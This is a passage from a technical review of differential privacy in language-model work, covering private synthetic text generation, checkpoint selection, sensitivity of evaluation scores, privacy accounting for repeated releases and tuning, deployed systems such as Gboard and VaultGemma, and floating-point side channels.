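Earlier methods of this kind had produced fewer than ten texts at a reasonable ε. Amin and colleagues generated datasets ranging from 2,500 film reviews at ε = 1 to 200,000 Yelp reviews at ε = 10. In one test, a language model sorted news stories into four topics. It was right 78.7 percent of the time after reading 64 labelled synthetic examples generated at ε = 1, compared with 84.7 percent after reading 64 real ones and 24.8 percent with none.

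They also saved privacy budget on predictable tokens. A version of the sparse vector technique checks whether the private prompts and a public prompt lead to similar predictions. If they do, the token comes from the public prompt and does not count towards the budget's limit on private tokens. This helped most with structured records, where punctuation and field names are easy to predict. At ε = 1, it raised the number of generated film records from 94 to 893, and the share with valid syntax from 81 to 96 percent.

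The stated guarantees have some gaps. Amin and colleagues set δ to 1/n, while the usual advice is to keep it far below that. Their proof requires each record's group to be independent of the other records, but their program shuffled the records into groups of fixed size. They also did not count the privacy loss from tuning.

High accuracy on such tasks can also hide a lack of variety. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) measured the 2024 method with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. The method's synthetic reviews and news stories scored 0.14 to 0.16 at ε = 3 and ε = 10, while a second sample of real text scored about 0.87. On Yelp reviews, the method scored only 0.13 even without privacy protection, so noise was not the main problem. The method averages over records about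 unrelated subjects, and the average does not resemble any of them.

A different version of the model and a prompt with two examples raised the scores to between 0.39 and 0.64. Grouping similar records brought them to between 0.44 and 0.72. Most private clustering methods work poorly on long embeddings, so the researchers took the cluster centres from public Wikipedia text and used only ε = 0.1 for a noisy count of the private records near each centre.

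Using the median of the logits instead of the average lowered the reported ε from 3 to between 1.3 and 1.8, including the clustering, with similar quality. When the records in a group agree, one more record hardly moves the median. However, this guarantee is ex-post, and its ε depends on the private records, as in PATE, so publishing that ε could leak information.

### Clipping only what the private records add

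Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, reduced the number of records needed for each text. Much of a logit reflects grammar and general knowledge, which the model has without seeing any private record. They therefore run the model once more on a public prompt and clip only the difference that each record makes:

average logit = public logit + (1/B) · Σ clip(private logit − public logit).

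These differences spread about a tenth as widely as the logits, so a clipping limit C of about 1 is enough, whereas the earlier method needs about 8. The sensitivity is C/B, so by the same argument as before, generating T tokens satisfies zCDP with ρ = TC²/(2B²τ²).

Vinod and colleagues generated 1,000 hospital discharge summaries of up to 500 tokens with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. With seven private records per summary, the MAUVE score was 0.720 at ε = 10 and 0.669 at ε = 1. The same model scored 0.686 without private records, so using seven did not improve the score at ε = 1. With 31 records per summary, the scores were 0.750 and 0.692. The 2024 method needed 127 records to reach 0.701 at ε = 10, and it produced no text at ε = 1. These scores are not comparable with those for news and reviews because the data and embeddings differ.

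The formula for ρ explains the weak result at ε = 1. With seven records, 500 tokens, δ = 10⁻⁶ and the temperature of 1.1 used in these tests, the formula limits C to about 0.06. The seven records together can then shift the odds between two tokens by at most about 12 percent, so the text stays close to what the public model would write without them. At ε = 10, they can change the odds by a factor of nearly three.

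InvisibleInk also scored higher than Aug-PE on the discharge summaries at every setting, but in early tests the two were about equal on Yelp reviews, which resemble text that language models often see in training. InvisibleInk requires access to the logits and a provider whom the patients trust to run the model on their records, while Aug-PE requires neither.

### Why a developer cannot choose among all texts at once

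In the token-by-token method, every private token adds to the privacy loss. The developer could in principle make a single choice among all possible texts instead, scoring each text by the number of private messages it matches well. The model that Amin and colleagues used in 2024 has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, so there are about 10²⁷⁰⁴ possible texts of 500 tokens. The exponential mechanism would have to compute a weight for each of them before drawing one, which no computer can do.

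Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem either. At ε = 1, the bound on the loss is 2·ln(m/β), which is about 12,500 records for this many texts. The file has only 10,000 records, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Vinod and colleagues also cite a 2011 result by Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient general method can generate private synthetic data that preserves the relationship between every pair of attributes. Public models partly avoid this obstacle because they already assign higher probability to plausible texts.

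Markov chain methods can sometimes draw from a huge set of texts without listing it. They start from one text and make many small random changes, accepting or rejecting each according to the scores. The output's distribution gradually approaches the exponential mechanism's, but the privacy proof applies only to the exact distribution. If the developer starts from a real patient's message to save time and stops too early, the output may still contain most of that message.

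To keep a guarantee, the developer needs a bound on the error. Suppose that, on every dataset, the approximate sampler A gives each set of outputs a probability within γ of the exact mechanism M. Then

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + γ ≤ e^ε·Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + γ ≤ e^ε·Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)γ.

The sampler satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ = (1 + e^ε)γ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, γ must be below 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Establishing this bound requires a proof that covers every possible dataset, including those on which the chain moves slowly. Checking that the output looks right is not enough.

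Small changes to a token sampler can also break the privacy guarantee. Language models often draw only from the k tokens with the highest logits. If private records determine that list, one record can remove a token from it and so reduce the token's probability from a positive number to zero, which no finite ε allows. InvisibleInk instead builds a slightly longer list from the public logits alone, usually with about ten extra tokens.

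*ER-AE* (2019), an earlier system for disguising an author's style, split its large vocabulary into two sets to make sampling manageable. The paper's proof gives only (ε + ln s)-differential privacy for a vocabulary of s tokens. With 256,128 tokens, ln s adds 12.5 to the privacy parameter for every token.

A developer who needs only a few texts can avoid approximate sampling by having the public model write 1,000 candidates and running the exact exponential mechanism on that list. At ε = 1, there is a 95 percent probability that the chosen text matches at most about 20 fewer private messages than the best candidate does. But the chosen text will be poor if none of the candidates resembles the private messages.

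## When scores for generative models break the error bounds

When the exponential mechanism chooses among 100 checkpoints at ε = 1, the chosen checkpoint scores at most about 15Δ below the best one with 95 percent probability, where Δ is the sensitivity of the score. This bound is useful only if one patient can change each score only slightly and the score measures what the developer wants from the model. Many scores for generated text and images fail at least one of these conditions.

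### Correct answers

A count of correct answers has sensitivity 1, because each record adds either 0 or 1. The same is true of a count of passes on any yes-or-no test of generated text, if the result for one record does not depend on the others.

The test may still miss an important error. If a summary of a patient's message passes whenever it names the right symptom, a checkpoint that also invents a second symptom gets a perfect score. The developer can require a summary to name the right symptom and invent no others, and the sensitivity stays at 1.

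### Log loss has no upper limit

Log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the real text or the correct label. The loss is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 21 when p is one in a billion. It has no maximum, so one patient can change the score by any amount, which makes the error bound infinite.

The usual remedy is to clip each record's loss at a limit C, which gives the total loss a sensitivity of C. With C = 5, the error bound for 100 checkpoints is 76 on the total loss, or 0.008 per record with 10,000 records and 0.38 per record with 200.

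Clipping can also reverse a ranking. In this example with ten messages, lower is better.

| Checkpoint | Loss on nine messages | Loss on the tenth | Average | Average clipped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 each | 20 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 each | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Checkpoint B has the lower average loss, but clipping at any limit above 1 and below 11 makes A look better. This reversal does no harm if the tenth message is gibberish, but it hides A's worst failure if the message comes from a patient with a rare disease.

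The true total loss of the chosen checkpoint exceeds that of the best checkpoint by at most 15C plus the amount clipping removed from the chosen checkpoint's losses. Lowering C by 1 reduces the first term by 15 and raises the second by the number of messages with losses above C. The bound is therefore smallest when about 15 messages have losses above C, regardless of the size of the file. The developer has to estimate this value of C from public messages or use some of the privacy budget to find it.

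### Ratings by a judge model

For open-ended text, developers often ask another language model to rate each output, for example from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 from each rating gives a range of 0 to 4 and a sensitivity of 4. With 100 checkpoints, the error bound is then 0.006 rating points per record for 10,000 records and 0.30 for 200 records.

This holds only if each prompt to the judge contains one private record. If a prompt contains ten, one of them could change all ten ratings, and the sensitivity rises to 40.

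Judges also make random errors, but these average out, unlike bias. If repeated ratings of the same output have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 10,000 records has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 0.2 points, and checkpoint A writes long answers 60 percent of the time and checkpoint B 10 percent. The bias then gives A a 0.1-point advantage over B, which is 16 times the privacy bound for 10,000 records. More records would not reduce this advantage, but comparing the judge with human raters on public examples could reveal the bias.

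### Scores computed on a whole set

Some scores compare all the private records with all the generated samples, so one record's effect is harder to see. The share of private records that have a similar generated sample is a count divided by n, the number of private records, so replacing one record changes it by at most 1/n. The share of generated samples that have a similar private record can change much more, because every generated sample could resemble the same patient's record and no other. Replacing that record could lower the score from 100 percent to 0.

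The distance between average embeddings is safer. If every embedding has length at most 1, replacing one of the n private records moves their average embedding by at most 2/n, so the distance also changes by at most 2/n.

FID, a common distance for images, also compares how the features vary. With a single feature between 0 and 1, the formula is

(μ − μ′)² + (s − s′)²,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the private records, and μ′ and s′ are those of the generated samples. Suppose the feature is 0 for all 10,000 private records. Changing one of them to 1 raises μ only to 0.0001, but raises s to 0.01. If half the generated samples are at 0 and half at 1, the distance falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

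One record can therefore change this distance by 0.01, 100 times as much as it can change an accuracy. The error bound for 100 checkpoints is at least 0.15. With 200 records, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so it no longer limits the error.

A low distance also may not mean that the generated data suits its intended use. *How to DP-fy Your Data* warns that images with a good FID can be poor training data for a classifier, and that images with a poor FID can be useful for training one. It recommends testing synthetic data on a model similar to the one that will use it.

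### Protecting people instead of records

So far each patient has had one record. A patient with 50 records can change a count of correct answers by 50, which raises the error bound from 15 records to 760, or 7.6 percentage points of 10,000 records. If 200 patients have 50 records each, the bound in percentage points is the same as if they had one each.

The developer could leave the noise unchanged, but a guarantee of ε = 1 per record would then weaken to ε = 50 per patient. Zadicario and Milo tested their method on 100,000 Uber pickups and assumed that each pickup was a different person. Anyone who took several of those rides has weaker protection than the stated ε implies.

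It is not always clear whose data a record contains. An email can contain its recipients' secrets as well as its sender's, and one person may use two accounts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that developers almost never have data that identifies every person connected with every record.

Sometimes the privacy unit has to be larger than a person. If 20 hospitals supply 500 records each and each hospital wants protection as an institution, the error bound is 7,600 of the 10,000 records. Giving each hospital a single vote would not help, because the bound would then be 15 of 20 votes, about the same share.

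### Limiting each person's contribution

The simplest cap keeps one record per person. Suppose 5,000 patients wrote one message each and 100 patients wrote 50 each. Keeping one message per patient leaves 5,100 messages and lowers the bound from 7.6 percentage points to 0.3. Averaging each patient's results gives the same bound and uses every message.

Both methods change what the score measures, because the 100 frequent writers send half of the messages but make up only 2 percent of the patients. Suppose checkpoint A is right on 95 percent of their messages and 85 percent of the others, while B is right on 89 and 90 percent. A then scores higher when averaged over messages (90.0 to 89.5 percent), but B scores higher when averaged over patients (90.0 to 85.2 percent).

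A developer who cares about messages needs a cap that balances this distortion against the noise. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) solves this problem for publishing one average with Laplace noise. It minimises the worst-case error by capping everyone's influence at that of the person with the ⌈2/ε⌉-th largest number of records, which is the second largest when ε = 1.

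The same reasoning applies to the choice among 100 checkpoints. With a cap of T records, the noise adds an error of at most 15.2T records. The cap can also distort the comparison by up to k − T records for each patient with k > T records. The total is smallest when T is the 16th-largest contribution. In the example this is 50, so the developer should not cap. If only ten patients had 50 messages and all the others had one, T would be 1, and the bound would fall from 760 records to about 505.

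Rameshwar and Tandon tested their cap on invented bus speeds between 0 and 65 km/h. In one test, 100 people supplied one value each and another person supplied ten. By their formula, the cap reduces the average noise at ε = 1 from 5.9 to 0.6 km/h. The cap clearly beat both no cap and a widely used method from 2019. The 2019 method spends half its privacy budget on estimating the cap, and it did slightly worse than no cap. However, Rameshwar and Tandon's cap pulls values towards the middle of the range, where the invented speeds were centred. Their method also treats the number of records per person as public.

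Records that belong to several people need a different kind of cap. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) selects as many records as it can while keeping each person in at most b of them. This selection can depend heavily on one person. Suppose b = 1 and the records are threads, where thread 1 links patients 1 and 2, thread 2 links patients 2 and 3, and so on. Going through them in order selects threads 1, 3, 5 and so on. Without patient 1, thread 1 disappears and the procedure selects threads 2, 4, 6 and so on, so every selected record changes. The privacy analysis has to account for this effect or treat the links between people and records as fixed.

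### Smooth sensitivity

The FID example used an unusual dataset in which every record was the same. If the private feature has a standard deviation of 0.3, one record among 10,000 can change the distance by at most about 0.0003. Using this smaller value directly would be unsafe, because the amount of noise could then reveal something about the data. Smooth sensitivity therefore also takes account of nearby datasets:

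S(D) = max over t of e^(−βt)·L_t(D).

Here L_t(D) is the most that one person can change any score on any dataset within t changes of D. In the example, hundreds of records would have to change before L_t rose much, so S stays near 0.0003, about a thirtieth of the 0.01 above.

Chaves and colleagues use this value in Smooth Noisy Max, which adds noise to every score in proportion to S and releases the name of the candidate with the highest noisy score. With Laplace noise of scale 4S/ε, their error bound is no worse than the usual one when S is at most half the ordinary sensitivity. The Laplace version also requires a positive δ.

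In their experiments, taking the maximum over all candidates made L_t rise quickly to the ordinary sensitivity. They therefore gave the best candidate a score of 1 and all others 0. One person's data can change these scores only if the best candidate's lead over the runner-up is small, so S falls as the lead grows.

For counts, this discards useful information. By the method's bound, with 100 candidates, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the best candidate needs a lead of about 99 records for the method to find it with 95 percent probability. The exponential mechanism needs a lead of about 15 when it uses the counts themselves.

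The measured gains are hard to interpret for the same reason. On a mushroom dataset, random forests using the method at ε = 0.01 matched forests using permute-and-flip at ε = 1. But permute-and-flip also received scores of 1 and 0, so a lead of 500 votes was no more useful than a lead of one. On handwritten digits, where the leading classes were close, all the private methods did poorly. For single decision trees, the competing methods used a different score, and the largest improvement in accuracy was 8.6 percent.

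The privacy proof also has gaps. It treats the other candidates' noise as identically distributed on both datasets, although the scale of that noise depends on the data. It also counts δ once for a whole set of candidates instead of once for each, the same mistake as in the false 2023 claim about Gaussian noise. For trees and forests, the printed formula for a lead of j is e^(−jε), but the condition for Laplace noise at δ = 10⁻⁶ requires about e^(−jε/29). If the experiments used the printed formula with Laplace noise, they added too little noise.

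### A separate sensitivity for each candidate

One person's data can sometimes change some candidates' scores much more than others. *Private Selection with Heterogeneous Sensitivities* (Antonova, Laro and colleagues, 2025) shows that scaling each candidate's noise to its own sensitivity can remove all protection. In the paper's example, candidate 1 always scores 0 and gets no noise. Candidate 2 scores ½ on one dataset and −½ on its neighbour, and gets exponential noise, which is never negative. Candidate 1 can then win only on the second dataset, so releasing candidate 1 reveals that the developer used that dataset.

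The 2016 variant that Zadicario and Milo use avoids this by comparing candidates in pairs. With t = (2/ε)·ln(m/β), candidate i gets the new score

min over j of [(q_i − tΔ_i) − (q_j − tΔ_j)] / (Δ_i + Δ_j).

One person can change the numerator by at most Δ_i + Δ_j, so the new score has sensitivity 1 and works with ordinary report noisy max. The main text of the paper bounds the loss relative to each candidate i by (2Δ_i/ε)·ln(m/β), but the appendix proof gives a factor of 4 instead of 2. With the factor of 4, the bound for the $10 checkpoint in the earlier example is a fifth of the standard one rather than a tenth. Zadicario and Milo's experiments do not measure how much this step contributes.

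The term tΔ_i penalises sensitive candidates, which hurts accuracy when the best candidate is sensitive. Suppose candidate A leads B by 100 points, and one person can change A's score by 20 points but B's by only 1. At ε = 1, ordinary report noisy max with exponential noise chooses A 96 percent of the time. With β = 0.05, the variant subtracts 148 points from A and 7 from B, and chooses A only 19 percent of the time.

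Antonova and colleagues reverse the sign of t to favour sensitive candidates. They recommend this version when high scores go with high sensitivity, and the original when high scores go with low sensitivity. On film and book recommendations, where high scores mostly went with high sensitivity, the reversed version did best at small ε. The original did worse than report noisy max on all three datasets. The tests estimated the sensitivities from the users' own data and left out the privacy loss from first listing each user's top 500 items, so they compare accuracy rather than complete private systems. Antonova and colleagues consider report noisy max safer when the relationship between scores and sensitivity is unknown.

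### Privacy noise and sampling error

Even without privacy, the checkpoint that does best on the validation records may not be the best for future patients. Suppose that for 4 percent of records, one of two checkpoints is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their measured accuracies on n validation records then has a standard error of √(0.04/n). To cover all 100 checkpoints with 95 percent probability, the developer must allow for about √(2·ln(100/0.05)), or 3.9, standard errors. The table compares this allowance with the exponential mechanism's bound, in percentage points.

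| Validation records | Sampling error | Privacy, ε = 1 | Privacy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Sampling error and the privacy bound are equal at

n = 2·ln(m/β)/(0.04·ε²),

which is 380 records at ε = 1 and 38,000 at ε = 0.1. With 10,000 records and ε = 1, removing the privacy protection would therefore improve the choice very little. In DP-ES, by contrast, the privacy noise is about ten times the sampling error.

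### Near-identical checkpoints

Saving checkpoints more often increases m but may not produce a better model. If a developer saves ten near-copies of each of ten distinct checkpoints, the bound at ε = 1 rises from 10.6 to 15.2 records, while the best score stays about the same.

The actual loss hardly changes in this case, because the copies multiply the weight of good and bad checkpoints equally. A more precise bound takes this into account. If k candidates score within a of the best, the loss is at most

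a + (2Δ/ε)·ln(m/(kβ))

with probability 1 − β. Ten copies of the best checkpoint among 100 candidates give k = 10, which brings the bound back to 10.6 records plus the small difference a.

Unequal numbers of copies can make the exponential mechanism much more likely to choose a worse checkpoint. If the best checkpoint leads a single rival by ten records, the mechanism at ε = 1 chooses the rival less than 1 percent of the time. If there are 99 copies of the rival, it chooses one of them 40 percent of the time.

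Adding 90 substantially different checkpoints to a pool of ten can be worthwhile. If true accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 100 is on average about one point better than the best of ten. Adding them raises the privacy bound by 4.6 records, which is 0.05 points with 10,000 validation records but 2.3 points with 200.

A developer can remove near-identical checkpoints by keeping only every tenth one, or by dropping any that give almost the same outputs as another on public text. Comparing checkpoints on the private records instead would add to the privacy loss.

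## When repeated choices break the privacy accounting

A guarantee of ε = 1 for choosing a checkpoint covers one choice, made by a rule fixed in advance. Development teams make many choices using the same records and write down only a few of them. According to *DPolicy* (2025), organisations generally report each private release in isolation, although the combined ε can quickly become too large to guarantee much privacy.

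Suppose the developer releases a new model every week for a year, each time using the exponential mechanism at ε = 1 to choose among 100 checkpoints on the same 10,000 patients' records. Simple addition gives a total of 52. By the ε²/8 rule, each choice satisfies 0.125-zCDP, so the whole year satisfies 6.5-zCDP. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the standard conversion gives

ε = 6.5 + 2√(6.5 · ln 10⁶) ≈ 25.

This halves the total but still guarantees almost no privacy, since e²⁵ is more than 70 billion. The saving also depends on the exponential mechanism's bounded range. For a method known only to satisfy pure differential privacy, the general ε²/2 rule gives 64, which is worse than simple addition.

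If each week's records come from different people, the total privacy loss stays at 1 under the add-or-remove convention, even when each week's checkpoints build on the one chosen the week before. But a patient whose messages appear in ten of the weekly files can have a privacy loss of 10. The developer therefore has to keep all of a patient's messages in the same week's file.

The table compares five ways to choose a checkpoint each week for a year. The last column is the 95 percent bound on how far each week's choice falls short of the best checkpoint, in percentage points of accuracy.

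| Validation records | ε each week | Total ε per patient | Bound on the weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 10,000 patients, simple addition | 1 | 52 | 0.15 |
| Same 10,000 patients, zCDP | 1 | 25 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 new patients every week | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 patients split into 52 groups | 1 | 1 | 7.9 |
| Same 10,000 patients, zCDP | 0.052 | 1 | 2.9 |

Using new patients every week is clearly best, but a small clinic may not have enough of them. If it has only 10,000 patients for the whole year, reusing all of them with a smaller ε each week is better than splitting them into weekly groups of 192. The two plans would have the same bound under simple addition, so the better bound for reuse comes entirely from zCDP accounting, which requires a small δ. Using all 10,000 patients each week also gives much less sampling error.

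### Steps that nobody counts

The table assumes that the weekly choice is the only use of the validation records. In practice, engineers watch the validation accuracy during training, and abandon a run or lower its learning rate when the curve flattens. The curve may never leave the company, but these decisions determine which checkpoints exist, and one patient's record can change a close decision. The privacy proof for the final choice assumes that the checkpoints do not depend on the validation records. Training-loss curves cause the same problem for patients in the training data, because DP-SGD protects the model's parameters but not a log of exact losses.

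Adding noise to the curve would solve this with little privacy loss. A curve of 100 accuracies with noise of 20 records (0.2 percentage points) on each point satisfies 0.125-zCDP, the same guarantee as one choice at ε = 1. Engineers can then study the noisy curve as often as they like. A curve measured on public records uses none of the privacy budget.

Early stopping must be accounted for separately for training and validation patients. For the training patients, Ponomareva and colleagues advise fixing the privacy budget and the maximum number of epochs first, then setting the noise to match. The guarantee for the full run then covers stopping at any earlier point, but not training beyond the maximum. Stopping when the exact accuracy on the validation patients' records reaches a target is another use of those records that the privacy accounting omits.

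The sparse vector technique can be used to test whether accuracy has reached the target after each of 100 checkpoints, and only the one positive answer uses privacy budget. At ε = 1, its answers are correct to within 66 records with 95 percent probability. The corresponding bound for finishing the run and choosing among all 100 checkpoints is 15 records, so early stopping makes sense only if it saves enough computing time to justify the larger error.

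A developer may also look at the exact scores, keep the best ten checkpoints, and run the exponential mechanism on those ten. If checkpoints 12 and 40 are nearly tied for tenth place, one patient's record can determine which of them makes the list. That record can therefore change a checkpoint's probability of release from positive to zero, which no finite ε allows. Keeping all 100 checkpoints avoids the problem and raises the bound by less than five records.

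Choosing training settings can also leave a gap in the privacy accounting. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* chooses only the learning rate of its baseline models privately. If the earlier search for the other settings used the same people's records, the stated privacy guarantee does not cover that search.

Publishing the winner's exact score can remove all the privacy protection that a private selection provided. If the developer announces that the released checkpoint labelled 9,101 of the validation records correctly, an attacker who has all but one of the records can run the checkpoint on them and subtract to learn whether it labelled the missing record correctly. Rounding the score does not help when the count lies next to a rounding boundary. Adding Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 does help, and the noise's standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points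 is only half the sampling error. The developer could instead report the accuracy on a public test set.

A computer crash can cause a release that the privacy accounting misses. If a training run restarts from an old checkpoint, it repeats some rounds with fresh noise, and anyone who sees both versions can average some of the noise away. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, that prevents this. In the paper's example, a program publishes a checkpoint every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It can resume only from a state saved after one of rounds 200 to 205.

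### What deployed models state about their privacy

Gboard's repeated releases are unusually well documented. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report on more than twenty models trained on what people type, with ρ between 0.2 and 2. The privacy guarantee applies to each device, so someone who types on two phones has weaker protection.

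Xu and colleagues say they "do not account for privacy cost of modest amount of hyperparameter tuning". They tuned the learning rate and clipping limit in smaller runs, with 500 devices per round instead of 6,500. The best values hardly differed between languages, so they concluded that the tuning was probably unnecessary.

Each model has its own guarantee, but a phone can help train several. For Spanish in Spain, ρ was 0.81 for an earlier next-word model, 0.35 and 0.52 for two newer ones, and 0.89 for a model that re-ranks suggestions during typing. A phone that took part in all four would have a total ρ of 2.57. Xu and colleagues point out that each of their models has a lower ρ than the US Census Bureau's figure of more than 2.6, but the total for that phone would be almost the same as the Census figure.

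The 2026 system lets outsiders check part of the accounting. Phones upload encrypted text, and only programs on a public list, running inside protected hardware, can decrypt it. Each program can contain its own limit on ρ, so an outsider can add up the limits of all the programs that may read the same upload. One English model had a ρ of 0.215, about a third of the 0.641 for the model then in use, and users typed about equally well with both.

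Daly and colleagues compared checkpoints in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The ρ of 0.215 covers the training but not this comparison. They tried only one training configuration per model, and suggest that a future program could do the tuning itself, so that the public could inspect the tuning too.

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD on a 13-trillion-token dataset. It states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together, so a sequence does not correspond to a single document or person.

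The training data can also contain the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. If the copies of a short document lie in seven different sequences, its guarantee weakens to ε = 14 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ under the general rule for groups. Someone whose writing fills hundreds of sequences has practically no formal protection. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the blog post *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can usually provide one that occurs in many. They recommend protecting whole users where it is clear which data belong to whom.

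The stated δ is also less strict than it looks. Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is about 1/n, where n is the number of sequences, and the usual advice is to keep it far below that. This advice guards against a worst case in which a mechanism occasionally publishes a whole record. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise and does not fail in this way, so the risk is smaller.

To plan the final run, the VaultGemma team trained seven models with different learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level. They also trained models for five different numbers of steps. *VaultGemma* does not report the privacy loss from these runs. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, is not private. If the tuning runs or the tokenizer used private text, the ε of 2.0 does not cover what they reveal about that text.

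The choice of unit matters in practice. Google prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained without differential privacy.

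This does not contradict the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. Diwan and colleagues also had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained these passages. Some completions may come from similar text instead.

Research papers differ even more in how they account for tuning. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* tuned the learning rate and batch size on an artificial dataset and reused the values for all the real ones, so tuning added no privacy loss. *DP-LAC* (2026) gives competing methods that need tuning a third of the privacy budget for each run, so that the whole search stays within the total. Its own method gets the full budget because it needs no tuning of its privacy settings.

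*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) does not include its tuning in the privacy guarantee. The paper acknowledges that the results leak information about the validation set, which "would be unacceptable if applied to a real learning problem". Two papers can therefore report the same ε even if it covers a whole search in one and only the last training run in the other.

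### Should the guarantee include tuning?

Much of what influences a model cannot be included in the privacy accounting. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of an engineer who picks good initial settings after years of working with a dataset. In companies, the dataset also keeps changing as users join and leave. The researchers consider it most important to train the released model with differential privacy, and regard attacks that use the settings to learn about the data as mainly theoretical.

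The leak is also likely to be small. A choice among ten learning rates reveals at most 3.3 bits, and an attacker who sees only the model has to infer the choice from noisy parameters. Pradhan and colleagues found no significant extra leakage from tuning in any of their tests on models trained with differential privacy, and concluded that the current bounds are probably loose. Xiang and colleagues call it counterintuitive that revealing only the best run should use much more of the privacy budget.

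Accounting for the privacy loss from selection can also make a strict guarantee impractical. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees, aims for ε ≤ 0.1. Private selection would double or triple ε, which the system's developers consider too large an increase.

However, ε bounds the worst case, in which one bit is enough to reveal whether someone was in the data. Counting the repeated choices also raises ε by a tolerable amount in many cases. In the earlier example with random stopping, a search with ten expected runs raised ε from 2.14 to 3.45.

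Developers can often avoid the added privacy loss by tuning on public data. They can also tune small models and transfer the settings to a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) presents a transfer rule that never uses the private data. If the small models train on private records, though, the privacy guarantee still has to cover the entire search, not just one small run.

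Ponomareva and colleagues recommend stating at least the guarantee for the final training run, and ideally also a weaker guarantee that covers the tuning. This is a sensible compromise for a few broad settings such as the learning rate. Leaving out the final choice among checkpoints is harder to justify, because making that choice privately at ε = 1 loses at most about 15 correct answers in 10,000.

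### Why a private choice cannot remove memorised text

Many developers fine-tune a pretrained model on their own records with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning records. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes a workflow for protecting a company's fine-tuning dataset from extraction.

For someone whose text was in the pretraining data, fine-tuning on other people's records and choosing a checkpoint are both post-processing, so they cannot add a privacy guarantee that the pretrained model lacks. If that model can reproduce a patient's letter, fine-tuning may happen to remove that ability, but the privacy proof does not guarantee that it will.

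The developer could try to avoid such leaks when choosing a checkpoint, but a private choice must not depend much on any one person's record. Suppose 50 of 100 equally accurate checkpoints can reproduce the letter. The developer adds the letter to the validation file and subtracts one point from the score of every checkpoint that reproduces it. At ε = 1, the exponential mechanism still releases one of those 50 checkpoints 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the penalty.

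No other method with pure differential privacy at ε = 1 can do much better. If it would choose one of the 50 checkpoints half the time without the letter in the file, it must still choose one at least 18 percent of the time with the letter there. A developer who finds such a leak should discard the 50 checkpoints. The stated ε then no longer covers the choice, and discarding them may reveal that the letter was in the file, but that is less harmful than publishing the letter.

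Real protection has to begin with pretraining, as it did for VaultGemma, and this lowers accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11 percent of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy.

### When the software does not match the proof

Floating-point rounding, which can break the exponential mechanism, also affects methods that add noise. In an example from Tumult Labs' *Tiny bits matter*, adding noise to 1 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic always gives a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, but adding noise to 0 may not. Someone who sees a result that is not a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ therefore knows that the true value was not 1, however large the noise was.

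Ilya Mironov used this kind of weakness in Laplace noise to reconstruct a dataset of 18,000 records, although the total stated ε was below 10⁻⁶. He also showed that rounding the flawed output afterwards does not fix the weakness.

*Avoiding Floating-Point Side Channels in the Report Noisy Max with Gap Mechanism* (Tong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses the version of report noisy max that also publishes the winner's lead over the runner-up. When the scores are whole numbers and the program publishes only the winner's name, it can get exactly the right probabilities by replacing exponential noise with geometric noise, which takes only whole-number values. But when the program also publishes the gap, the last digits of that number can leak information. Geometric noise does not fix this, because the privacy proof for the gap depends on differences between continuous noise values.

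The solution splits each exponential noise value into a whole number and a fraction. The program uses only integer arithmetic and computes the fractions just precisely enough to order the candidates correctly. It then rounds the gap to a resolution chosen in advance, such as 2⁻¹⁰. The output has the same distribution as if an ideal computer had run the original method and rounded the gap. In tests, the secure version was moderately slower.

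Gaussian noise has similar weaknesses. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) demonstrated a floating-point attack that also works on models trained with DP-SGD. Samplers that avoid floating-point numbers can still leak, because the time they take to draw a noise value can reveal its size. An attacker who can time the program may then be able to subtract the noise.

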